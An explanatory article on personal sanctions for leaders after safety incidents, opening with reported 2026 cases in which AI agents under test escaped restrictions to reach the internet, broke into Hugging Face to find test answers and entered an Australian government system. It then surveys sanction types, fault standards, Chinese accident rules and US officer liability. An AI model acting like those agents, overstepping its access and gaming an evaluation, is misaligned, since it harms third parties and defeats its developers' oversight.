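# Personal sanctions on executives and officials after serious safety incidents

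## What counts as a personal sanction, and why AI incidents raised the question

When a company or public agency breaks a safety rule and serious harm follows, the penalty can fall on the organisation, its leaders or both. A personal sanction is a penalty on an individual leader: a forced public admission of fault, lost pay, removal from the post, a legal ban on holding similar posts, a fine or prison. The leader may be an executive, who runs a company or a major part of it, or an official, who has a comparable role in a government or ruling party. People have argued for decades about such penalties in banking, mining, aviation and the food industry. In artificial intelligence, the argument was mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026, when AI systems that companies were still testing broke into other organisations' computers.

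### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they found a way to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and they broke into part of its systems between 11 and 13 July. In a technical report in August, OpenAI said the agents had run their own code on 41 of the machine processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials and some private data.

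*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, later reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed, and that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. OpenAI also described a test run by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website because its address happened to match a fictional target's.

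The case that drew the largest political reaction was in Australia. An OpenAI model was assigned to research public spending on medicines for skin disease in the state of Victoria. When it could not get the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government system, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own, according to ABC Color's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). The system belonged to a portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and the model entered it in June. OpenAI learnt of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had reached patient records,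 and a government task force is investigating.

The known harm from the Hugging Face breach is modest. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes limited monetary harm and no physical injury. The incident is serious mainly as a near miss, since the same abilities could have done much more harm if aimed at a hospital network.

It is harder to say whether anyone broke a rule. Slabe argues that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a string of crimes. But an AI system is not a legal person, and US and English law both attribute crimes to a company through a human being with a guilty mind. The main US hacking statute covers intentional access, and according to the law firm commentary Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), intent is hard to attribute to a company that did not know what its agent was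 doing. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive then said that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported, and Hugging Face did not sue.

Even the duty to report the breach is doubtful. Arnold and Llerena reviewed laws from California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The breach may meet some of those conditions, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it meets all of them. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that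 the state's law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

European law goes further. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most serious ones, according to Fortune (2026). LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked. The European Commission would not say when it received the wiki report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

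No report found up to early December 2026 shows an OpenAI executive losing pay or office over any of this. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still identified Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as chief executives. A few weeks earlier, Mark Chen still ran OpenAI's research and Greg Brockman was still its president, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*. Changes in pay are harder to detect than changes in office, because a company without publicly traded shares can usually keep its executives' earnings private. Florida's attorney general has sued Altman personally, which could lead to a sanction but is not one yet.

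None of the following departures from OpenAI in these months is a known case of a leader being punished for a safety failure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as part of a reorganisation. At that point OpenAI had not yet connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. David Robinson, who led the company's work on safety transparency, resigned in the autumn, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI лишилась руководителя по прозрачности систем безопасности* (2026). The people OpenAI dismissed were three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers call this a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

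### Six sanctions, from an apology to prison

The same handful of penalties recurs across industries and countries. In rough order of severity:

| Sanction | Who imposes it | How fast | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-criticism: an admission of fault, in writing or in public, on demand | A superior, a ruling party or a regulator | Days to weeks | Usually nothing beyond the post held |
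| Loss of pay: a withheld bonus, or clawback of pay already awarded | The board, sometimes on a regulator's orders | Months for a bonus, often years for clawback | Whatever trigger the contract or pay policy names |
| Removal: dismissal or forced resignation | The board, the shareholders, or the minister or party that made the appointment | Days to months | Often only a loss of confidence |
| Disqualification: a legal ban on a class of posts, for a set time or for life | A court or a regulator | Usually years | Unfitness or a specified breach |
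| Personal fine | A regulator or a court | Usually years | A breach, plus whatever fault the rule requires |
| Prison | A criminal court | Usually years | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt |

An apology is the closest thing to a sanction that the 2026 incidents have produced. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney in October after a parliamentary inquiry summoned him. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon opened with an apology and said, "Our response here was not good enough." This looks something like self-criticism, because a public body had demanded his attendance. But in a full self-criticism, a leader admits what he himself got wrong, and in the admissions of fault that The Straits Times quoted, Kwon spoke of "we" and "our" and described the company's failing.

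Some sanctions, such as clawbacks, can apply without proof of wrongdoing. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, listed companies must recover excess bonuses after they correct their accounts, even from executives who did nothing wrong. The rule covers accounting errors, though, not safety incidents.

Removal is quick but may not last. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he was back in the job within a week. That dispute did not follow a safety incident. A removed executive can also take the same kind of post at a competitor unless they are disqualified.

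The ranking is imprecise in places. A wealthy founder may mind losing the company far more than paying a fine, and a fine hardly counts as personal if the employer or an insurer refunds it. Prison is the heaviest penalty on any scale, and it does not always require intent. Slabe, who worked on Australian workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser, writes that under these offences officers can face up to 25 years in prison where negligence causes a death.

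For AI, the main distinction is between removal and disqualification. A board can cut a bonus or dismiss a chief executive because it has lost faith in him. Courts and regulators can impose sanctions such as disqualification only if somebody broke a rule, and it is unclear whether anybody did in the Hugging Face case.

### Four standards of fault

A fault standard is what an accuser must show about a person's conduct or state of mind before a sanction can follow. Lawyers mostly work with four. Strict liability requires no fault at all. Negligence means falling short of the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead regardless. Knowledge, when it concerns a result, means being practically certain that the result will come. (The last two follow the Model Penal Code, a template that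 many US states have drawn on. Its version of criminal negligence demands a gross departure from ordinary care.)

An invented case shows how much they differ. The safety team at an AI company sends the head of product a two-page memo. The team writes that in tests the new agent twice used passwords it had found online to enter systems outside its task, and asks for three weeks to fix this. The head of product approves the release two days later. Within a month, a customer's agent enters a hospital's booking system the same way, the system fails for two days, and patients miss treatment.

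Under strict liability, the prosecutor has to show only that she controlled the release and that it caused the harm. She would be liable with or without the memo, even if the safety team had signed off. The responsible corporate officer doctrine in US law comes close to this for public welfare offences, such as selling adulterated food. In *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), which Slabe discusses, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they had committed the act or known of it. An officer could still avoid liability by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

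Under a negligence standard, the outcome depends on what a competent head of product would have done that week. The memo counts heavily against her even if she never opened it, because a competent person in that job reads safety warnings before a launch. She has a decent defense if, for example, a second team had already fixed the fault and rerun the tests.

To show recklessness, the prosecutor has to prove her state of mind. If she read the memo, the case is strong, though she can argue that the risk looked small or that a delay had its own dangers. If she didn't read it, the case probably fails, unless she avoided it on purpose.

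Knowledge of the harm is nearly impossible to prove here. A warning that something might happen does not make anyone practically certain that it will, so she would be acquitted on almost any version of the facts. But a legislature could make it an offence to knowingly release over a written objection. If she had read the memo, she certainly knew of the objection, and she would be guilty whether or not a hospital ever suffered. So it matters what a proposal says a leader must have known, as well as which standard it names. One US Senate bill would make developers liable if they "had reason to know" of an agent's hacking abilities and lacked reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. That standard is much closer to negligence than to knowledge.

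The real case in July had warnings too, but they seem to have stopped at lower levels of the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported them, and OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. On 26 May agents got onto the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed instances of this. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, and they took the server offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the chain of events that ended in the Hugging Face breach began the next day.

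OpenAI wrote that in early July the significance of the agents' communications was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." If that is right, a charge of recklessness against those leaders looks weak. They may still have been negligent, because a competent manager might have made sure that such news reached her. But OpenAI has every reason to care how its account reads in court, and Mission Local reported that the outside investigators OpenAI let in agreed not to examine whether the company had acted appropriately on what it knew and when. Any finding of negligence, recklessness or knowledge would depend on the answer to that question.

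### What a sanction is for

People who call for a leader to be sanctioned can have quite different aims. One is deterrence, which means discouraging rule-breaking through the expected penalty. If an early launch is worth $1 million to an executive, and there is a 2 per cent chance that it causes harm which a regulator traces to her, a fine has to exceed $50 million before she can expect to lose money by launching. Few people can pay that, which is one reason for using bans and prison.

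Desert is the idea that a person who did wrong should suffer for it, whether or not the punishment deters anyone else. It fits badly with strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault. Slabe argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. The argument seems even stronger for a person who may go to prison.

Public answerability differs in requiring someone with authority to explain publicly what happened and accept responsibility for it. A private settlement cannot provide this. After the July breach, OpenAI and Hugging Face partnered to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for both but meant that no court would hear the evidence. A resignation provides some answerability even when the leader was not at fault, though it may also remove the person best able to explain what happened.

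The remaining purpose is to get an unfit person out of a post where she could do the same again. Her likely future conduct matters more here than her blame for the past, and the fitting sanction is removal, or disqualification if a rival might hire her.

People who weigh these purposes differently hold five views on whether to sanction leaders personally. The oldest is that responsibility comes with the position, so the head of an organisation should admit fault or resign after grave harm under his leadership, whatever he knew. A second group wants the law to impose fines, bans or prison on individuals whom a court or regulator finds responsible under a stated standard. Bank regulators in Britain and elsewhere prefer to assign duties to named people in advance, and to sanction a manager who failed to take reasonable steps within her own area. Supporters of entity liability would penalise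 only the company, since a failure such as the one in July can involve so many people that no single person's fault accounts for it. Many safety specialists in aviation and medicine would protect people who report incidents from punishment, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful violation, so that the person on call keeps writing down what went wrong.

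## Answering by office: public self-criticism and removal

Under the oldest of the five views, leaders answer by office, whatever they knew, and should publicly apologize or resign within days or weeks. This view requires no proof of fault, for two main reasons. First, a court may need years to establish who knew what, and people who have lost relatives want someone in authority to answer to them long before that. Second, if a regulator can sanction a leader only for what she knew, she is safer not knowing. A chief executive who would lose her post either way has a strong reason to make sure that warnings like those before the Hugging Face break-in reach her.

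Critics can object that removing a leader who did nothing wrong is unfair. Supporters can reply that nobody has a right to be a minister or a chief executive. They can also argue that removal should require less proof than prison because it is much less serious, and that the leader accepted the risk when taking the job.

Some evidence from China suggests that officials' career incentives affect workplace safety. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that worker death rates were two to three times as high at politically connected firms as at other firms. The gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets, some of which are "death ceilings", or yearly caps on fatalities. This fits the idea that officials are less likely to ignore safety problems when their own careers are at stake, although those provinces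 may have differed in other ways.

### How China's accident rules work

China has turned this view into a procedure. The State Council's *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例* (2007), a regulation on reporting and investigating work accidents, sorts accidents into four grades. Deaths usually decide the grade, but serious injuries or financial losses can too. A loss of 100 million yuan is enough for the top grade. The fines in the last column come from the Work Safety Law, last amended in 2021.

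| Grade | Deaths | Who investigates | Fine on the firm's principal officer, as a share of the previous year's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | County government | 40% |
| Larger | 3 to 9 | City government | 60% |
| Major | 10 to 29 | Provincial government | 80% |
| Especially major | 30 or more | State Council | 100% |

Staff at the site must tell the head of the firm immediately, and the head has one hour to tell the local government. Each level of government has two hours to notify the next, and accidents in the two highest grades are reported all the way up to the State Council. The government in charge appoints an investigation team from its own departments, the police, the disciplinary authorities and the trade union, and invites prosecutors to send someone. The team normally has 60 days to submit its report, or up to 120 with an extension. The report must cover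 what happened and why, and recommend how to punish the people responsible.

The government then has 15 days to rule on the report, or 30 to 60 for the most serious grade of accident. After that, state agencies discipline officials, the firm disciplines its own staff, and prosecutors handle any crimes. The Hunan Provincial Government's *湖南省生产安全事故调查处理办法* (2022), which applies the national regulation in that province, bars officials from closing a case until they have found the cause, dealt with those responsible, seen the repairs done and educated the people concerned, so punishment is a condition of closing it. An accident that hurts nobody can go through the same process if a government considers its effect on society serious enough, so the system could in principle cover a near miss.

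The fine falls on the firm's principal officer. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国安全生产法》的决定* (2021), the amendment behind the current law, makes this officer the "first person responsible" for the firm's safety. The Ministry of Emergency Management's *生产安全事故罚款处罚规定* (2024), which governs accident fines, defines the officer as the chair or general manager in a company and the factory or mine head in other kinds of firm. The definition also covers whoever actually controls the business, so an owner can't simply install a manager to take the penalty.

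The fine applies only if the officer failed to carry out her safety duties and that failure led to the accident, a condition that the Chongqing Emergency Management Bureau's *重庆市安全生产行政处罚裁量基准（试行）* (2024), a local scale of penalties, quotes from the law. An officer who loses her post or receives a criminal sentence over an accident may not run any production business for five years. If the accident was in one of the two most serious grades, the law bars her for life from running a firm in that industry.

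Officials answer under Party rules as well. The Chinese Communist Party's *中国共产党问责条例* (2019) holds a leadership team responsible for everything within its remit, but requires that the sanction match the fault. The lightest measure is a circulated criticism with an order to write a self-examination. The heavier ones are a formal admonition, suspension, transfer, ordered resignation, demotion or dismissal, and finally Party discipline, which can end in expulsion. Rules from 2009 also allowed officials to be ordered to apologize publicly. The State Council's older *国务院关于特大安全事故行政责任追究的规定* (2001) came closer to holding officials responsible simply because of their office. It exposed the heads of local governments to discipline after the gravest accidents if they had neglected their duties or merely bore "leadership responsibility".

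Serious accidents can lead to penalties for dozens of officials. After a fire killed 121 people in Jilin province in June 2013, the authorities dismissed a mayor and a Party chief within about five weeks. They penalised 73 officials over that fire and another accident, and planned to prosecute 35 more people, according to Claims Journal's *China Punishes Officials in Jilin After Deadly Workplace Lapses* (2013). Caixin's *China Punishes Scores of Officials for Negligence in Two Fatal Accidents* (2023) reports that sanctions reached provincial vice governors after a mine collapse and a factory fire in Anyang that killed 42. Such cases are a tiny part of the system's work. Jiang's *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (2026) reports that officials counted nine of the more than 19,800 workplace accidents in 2025 as major. County governments handle most of the rest.

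Most of these sanctions formally require some kind of fault, but officials can lose their posts within days, before the cause of an accident is known. On 25 December 2015, a gypsum mine collapsed in Pingyi county, two months after an explosion at a chemical plant there had killed nine. Five days later, 17 miners were still underground and nobody had established the cause, but the county's Party secretary, its head of government and two other senior officials had already been removed, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Senior county officials dismissed after second major work accident in two months* (2015).

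The Party can move this fast because it makes the appointments. In *免职衍生为问责手段的误区及化解*, a study of 30 Chinese cases, Hu and Jiang (2015) point out that removal from a post is legally an ordinary personnel decision, not a punishment. This means that no one has to find a breach first, and that the Party can easily give the official another post later.

### The Bohai oil rig

In November 1979 an oil rig capsized in the Bohai Sea while under tow in a storm, and 72 workers died. On 26 August 1980 all the major Chinese newspapers printed a self-criticism by Song Zhenming, China's petroleum minister, and he lost his post that day. By 1985 he was general manager of the China Oil Development Corporation, where he helped open large areas of the interior to foreign oil companies.

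Song's case is a rather poor example of a leader answering for his office. The sanction came nine months after the deaths, which is slower than the formal procedure would allow today. Song was also accused of personally falsifying reports during the investigation to cover up what had happened, so a regulator in a system that punishes only proven fault would have wanted him removed too.

Unlike a quiet dismissal, the self-criticism let readers across the country see a minister in charge of a prized state industry admit fault in print. But lower-ranking people received heavier penalties. A court in Tianjin convicted four people, including the head of the offshore bureau that ran the rig, while the minister was back in a senior oil job within five years. If the accusation was true, he had been willing to hide the causes of a fatal accident, which is a good reason to keep someone away from drilling,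 even though China may have needed his knowledge of its oilfields.

### Apologies from technology companies

China's regulators also use this approach when nobody has been physically harmed. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app, over vulgar content. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owned the app, published an apology almost immediately. He took the blame, wrote that the app had clashed with "socialist core values", and promised to increase the content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. He remained chief executive until 2021.

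The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has a more routine version. It summons a company, orders it to correct a fault by a deadline, and tells it to deal strictly with the staff responsible. In September 2025 it announced such measures against the social media platforms Xiaohongshu, Kuaishou and Weibo because their trending lists had carried too much celebrity gossip. The announcements named the companies but not the employees, which leaves each company to choose whom to punish, and it may well choose someone junior. Fines on named leaders, such as those on the heads of the ride-hailing company Didi, are a separate and rarer measure.

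A regulator that can close a founder's product overnight can easily get him to apologise, and he loses little by apologising if he keeps his job. The one useful part of the ByteDance letter was a numerical promise that outsiders could later check. But the letter apologised for content the authorities disliked, and officials who can demand an apology for a fatal explosion can just as easily demand one for a joke.

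### Ministers and parliamentary hearings

In parliamentary democracies, ministers by convention take responsibility for what their departments do. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in April 1982, three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands. An official review later found no grounds to blame the government for the invasion, and by 1984 he was secretary general of NATO. In Greece, the transport minister, Kostas Karamanlis, resigned the day after a train collision killed 57 people in 2023 and won re-election to parliament within months.

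Both men left faster than Song did and, at least formally, chose to go. In Greece, voters also had a say in whether one of them came back. But nothing enforces the convention, so a minister with her party's support can usually stay.

A parliament has even less power over a private company. The Australian committee that questioned OpenAI in October 2026 could not dismiss anyone there, and Altman's absence shows that it had little say over who testified. Nor did the committee's questioning produce the company's apology. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) had reported one on 29 September, a week before the company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney.

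Asked at the hearing why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that this was a mistake and said the company would now notify the affected party even before it fully understood an incident. It had done so within 48 hours for another breach the week before, of a New South Wales government system. Kwon also said OpenAI was checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 for other intrusions, The Straits Times reported.

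So a hearing can make people answer publicly, to a fair extent, without removing anyone. The 48-hour example counts for more than the apology because the New South Wales government can confirm or deny it. But the public still can't tell from the reported answers which executive should have acted differently.

### Scapegoats

When authorities need to remove someone quickly, they tend to choose whoever is easiest to remove. In April 2008 a high-speed train from Beijing to Qingdao crashed at 131 kilometres per hour, in what was then among China's worst rail accidents. Within hours the director and the Party secretary of the Jinan Railway Bureau had lost their posts, according to the Shanghai news site SHINE. The railway minister, Liu Zhijun, received an administrative punishment but remained minister until 2011, when the authorities removed him for an unrelated "severe violation of discipline".

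Officials may get protection from their department's influence as well as from their own rank. In *Structuring Crisis*, a dissertation on how China handles disasters, De Sapio (2016) argues that differences in government bodies' influence and control of information help determine which officials the leadership holds accountable. He ranked 39 bodies by influence, and Party organs such as those that run appointments and discipline ranked highest. The ranking is rough, partly because its data on car and banquet spending come from a single city. If his argument is right, some officials lose their posts partly because their departments could not defend them.

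The Party acknowledged part of the problem in its 2019 notice on the revised rules, admitting that accountability had been weak in some cases and too broad and simplistic in others (共产党员网, *中共中央印发《中国共产党问责条例》*, 2019).

Focusing on blame can also hinder the search for causes. Ma and Cheng (2017), in *危机学习的困境*, examined official reports on China's deadliest accidents and concluded that the focus on assigning responsibility limited what anyone could learn from them. They also faulted the lack of independent investigators and the tight deadlines. Investigators attributed the accidents mainly to officials who neglected their duties and regulators who were too lax, as one would expect when their reports must name people to punish.

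Supporters of answering by office can reasonably reply that if the head of an organization is removed automatically, investigators no longer need to build a case against that person and can concentrate on how the accident happened. This works only if removal carries no finding of guilt and the body that handles it does not also investigate the accident. The Chinese regulation gives both tasks to one team.

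### Confession on demand

The public cannot tell whether a required apology is sincere, but the families of dead workers gain something from an official admission of fault either way, because it goes on the record and makes later denials harder. Apologies more often fail because they are vague, such as "We should have done better," which does not commit anyone to anything.

The legal objection is more serious. An order to confess forces a person to state an opinion about his own guilt, and courts have disagreed about whether the state may do this. Japan's Supreme Court upheld an order in 1956 that required the losing side in a defamation case to publish an apology, reasoning that the text only admitted the facts and expressed regret. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled in 1991 that such orders violated freedom of conscience. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably prevent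 a regulator from ordering an executive to express remorse, although regulators routinely require companies to disclose facts.

An admission can also be used as evidence in court, so a lawyer defending Altman against Florida's lawsuit would tell him to avoid a sentence that begins "I failed to". Leaders who are asked to criticize themselves while lawsuits or prosecutions are pending will therefore mostly give careful statements about what "we" did. A regulator that wants information would do better to ask the leader for a signed account of what she knew, when she knew it and what she did, and let her decide whether to express remorse.

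### How often dismissed officials return

Chinese rules allow dismissed officials to return to office. An official removed through an accountability procedure may not hold a leading post for one year, or a post higher than the previous one for two years. A severe Party warning blocks promotion for one and a half to two years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China's Promotion of Disgraced Covid Official Sparks Backlash* (2024). An opinion article in China Daily (2014), a state newspaper, complained that dismissed officials were returning sooner than the rules permitted, without announcement or explanation.

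Several officials punished after well-known disasters later returned to office. Four of the six senior officials punished over a 2019 chemical plant explosion in Yancheng, which killed 78 people, later moved to equal or higher posts, according to Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024). Beijing dismissed the Party chiefs of Hubei province and its capital, Wuhan, early in the Covid outbreak, but both had new posts by August 2021, as Caixin's *Local Officials Dismissed for Botched Response to China’s Initial Covid Outbreak* (2021) reports. Both men from the Jinan Railway Bureau returned to senior rail jobs. Meng Xuenong lost office twice, as mayor of Beijing during the 2003 SARS epidemic and as governor of Shanxi after a mine-waste dam burst in 2008, and ChinaFile's *Unscathed by Scandals, Official Promoted* describes his appointment to another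 post.

There is little research on how often removed officials return to office. Hu and Jiang concluded from their 30 cases that return had become the norm, and that removal could shield officials, especially senior ones, from real punishment. But 30 cases and one explosion are not enough to estimate a national rate. Journalists rarely write about officials who never return, so samples of famous cases probably overstate the share who do. Still, return seems common among senior officials, and it seems that an official facing removal can reasonably hope for it.

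A columnist for SHINE claims that some officials agree to take the blame in return for a promise of later promotion. The column gives no evidence of such a bargain, and evidence would be hard to find. If some officials do make these bargains, removing them has no deterrent effect.

How much a comeback matters depends on what the removal was for. If it was meant to give the public an answer, a new job three years later does not undo that, though it may well make people feel cheated. The choice of new job matters much more if the purpose was to keep an unfit person away from danger. Mai, in *Vaccine scandal*, describes an official whom the authorities held responsible for the contaminated baby milk of 2008, which killed at least four children and made more than 10,000 people ill. When a scandal over substandard vaccines broke ten years later, he held a regulatory post. His return would have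 been far less troubling in a job unrelated to safety, such as one at a provincial culture bureau.

Denying officials a chance to recover their careers also has drawbacks. In 2018 most Chinese provinces began disqualifying local officials from promotion after a single major workplace accident, whatever else they achieved. *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, a brief from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, summarises Yi Chen and colleagues' study of 276 cities from 2015 to 2022. The researchers compared what local governments did in the 28 days before and after each accident with three or more deaths.

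Before the rule, officials worked to redeem themselves after an accident. New company registrations rose by about 10 per cent, environmental penalties rose by about 3 per cent, and sulphur dioxide emissions fell. Some of the activity was for show, since the new companies tended to be smaller. The extra effort was greatest among younger mayors and others with good prospects of promotion, who had the most to lose. It disappeared once the rule applied.

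The brief also credits the rule with a fall in accidents, so the lost effort has to be weighed against the lives the rule may have saved. These officials lost only their career prospects and kept their posts. That is the worst combination for effort, because a person with nothing left to gain stays in charge. A leader who leaves is replaced by someone who still has a career to protect.

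## Punishing individuals by law: fines, bans and prison

A leader who loses his post after an accident usually keeps the money he made from taking the risk. Some people therefore want courts and regulators to punish individuals. They argue that an executive gains personally when his company takes a risk, because much of his wealth is in its shares. If the risk leads to an accident and the company is fined, the other shareholders bear nearly all of the fine. On this view, he will keep taking such risks until the law threatens him with a personal penalty that matters to him.

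In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026), co-founder of the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol, applies this argument to AI. He writes that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone while risking nothing themselves, and that fines are a routine expense for their companies. He would penalise leaders who release a system they know to be seriously dangerous, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators. He doesn't say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Tsetis discloses that he invests in AI companies, including Anthropic and xAI, which could bias him for or against personal liability. It might slow those companies down, but he thinks it would also earn them public trust, which he credits for Nutrafol's success.

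The economist Dean Baker, writing on the progressive news site Common Dreams, wants AI executives to know that they could spend much of their lives in prison. He doesn't trust the current US administration to run a new regulator, so he looks to state prosecutors and existing laws. He compares testing a dangerous model without proper safeguards to drunk driving. The comparison is a good one, because drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. But existing law has no limit for testing AI agents comparable to the blood alcohol limit, which police can measure at the roadside.

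*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) has the most detailed scheme. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would make companies pay for any harm done by AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, even if the company was not at fault. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He wants personal liability because lawsuits take years and probably end in fines too small to matter to these companies.

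### An invented example

Suppose an executive owns 1 per cent of an AI company. If he releases a model before the safety tests are finished, the company's value will rise by $10 billion, and his own shares by $100 million. There is a 30 per cent chance that a regulator will fine the company $15 million for this. His share of the fine would be $150,000, so his expected loss is $45,000. These figures are invented, but with them his expected gain is more than 2,000 times his expected loss.

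The executive could also be fined personally. Because it is harder to trace a decision to one person than to a company, this example assumes a 5 per cent chance that he is fined. The fine would have to reach about $2 billion to cancel out his $100 million gain. If everything he owns is worth $500 million, no fine can deter him, because even losing all of it would cost him only $25 million in expectation.

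This is why advocates turn to bans and prison, which take away things other than money. A lifetime ban would take away most of the career a 35-year-old founder wanted, though someone who has just made $100 million can afford to retire. Prison is harder to dismiss, but if the chance of it were 5 per cent, it would deter him only if he dreaded the sentence at least as much as losing $2 billion. Some people would, but others would be so sure of their model or their lawyers that they would put the chance much lower.

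Harsher penalties can't make up for rare detection, although in theory doubling a sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of being caught. Sentences have a ceiling, and juries may hesitate to convict when the penalty seems excessive. If the chance of a personal sanction rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the fine needed to deter this executive would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, which the executive could pay. Legislators would probably achieve more by funding inspectors and requiring companies to keep records of who approved a release than by adding years to a sentence.

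The example is also partly an argument for higher company fines, which weakens its case for personal sanctions. A $15 million fine is trivial next to a $10 billion gain, so it wouldn't deter the other shareholders either. If the fine were about $33 billion, the early release would be a bad bet for all of them, including the executive. But a company may be unable to pay that much, and the executive may have sold his shares by the time the regulator acts.

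### Officers who did not know

American food and drug law makes it easier to convict executives because prosecutors don't have to prove what an executive knew. This rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from two Supreme Court cases.

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich. Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices upheld his conviction in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). They reasoned that Congress had chosen to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on a public that was "wholly helpless". They also quoted a congressional committee's complaint that some manufacturers saw the old penalties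 as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". Tsetis makes more or less the same complaint about AI companies today.

Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, wrote that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments. The majority refused to define which employees were responsible enough to be convicted and left this to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries, which gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to take such a job.

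The second case shows what an officer has to do to avoid conviction. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. The FDA found the same problem in Baltimore in late 1971 and wrote to him again in January 1972. Park asked his vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. In March inspectors found the warehouse cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated. Park testified that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

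The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). Officers in Park's position must look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. An officer who claims he was powerless must first produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent or correct the violation.

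An officer who delegates work still has some power over it. The majority was willing to assume that no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, but thought a president could deal with rats in 16 warehouses. The Philadelphia letter counted heavily against Park because it had warned him that his system of relying on subordinates was failing.

Lawyers still dispute whether this is strict liability or negligence. Justice Potter Stewart read the majority's rule as a negligence standard and agreed with it, but he dissented because he thought the judge's instructions to the jury were circular. In practice, an officer who has set up a good system and received no warnings should be fairly safe, since he could argue that he could have done nothing more, though the case law doesn't guarantee this.

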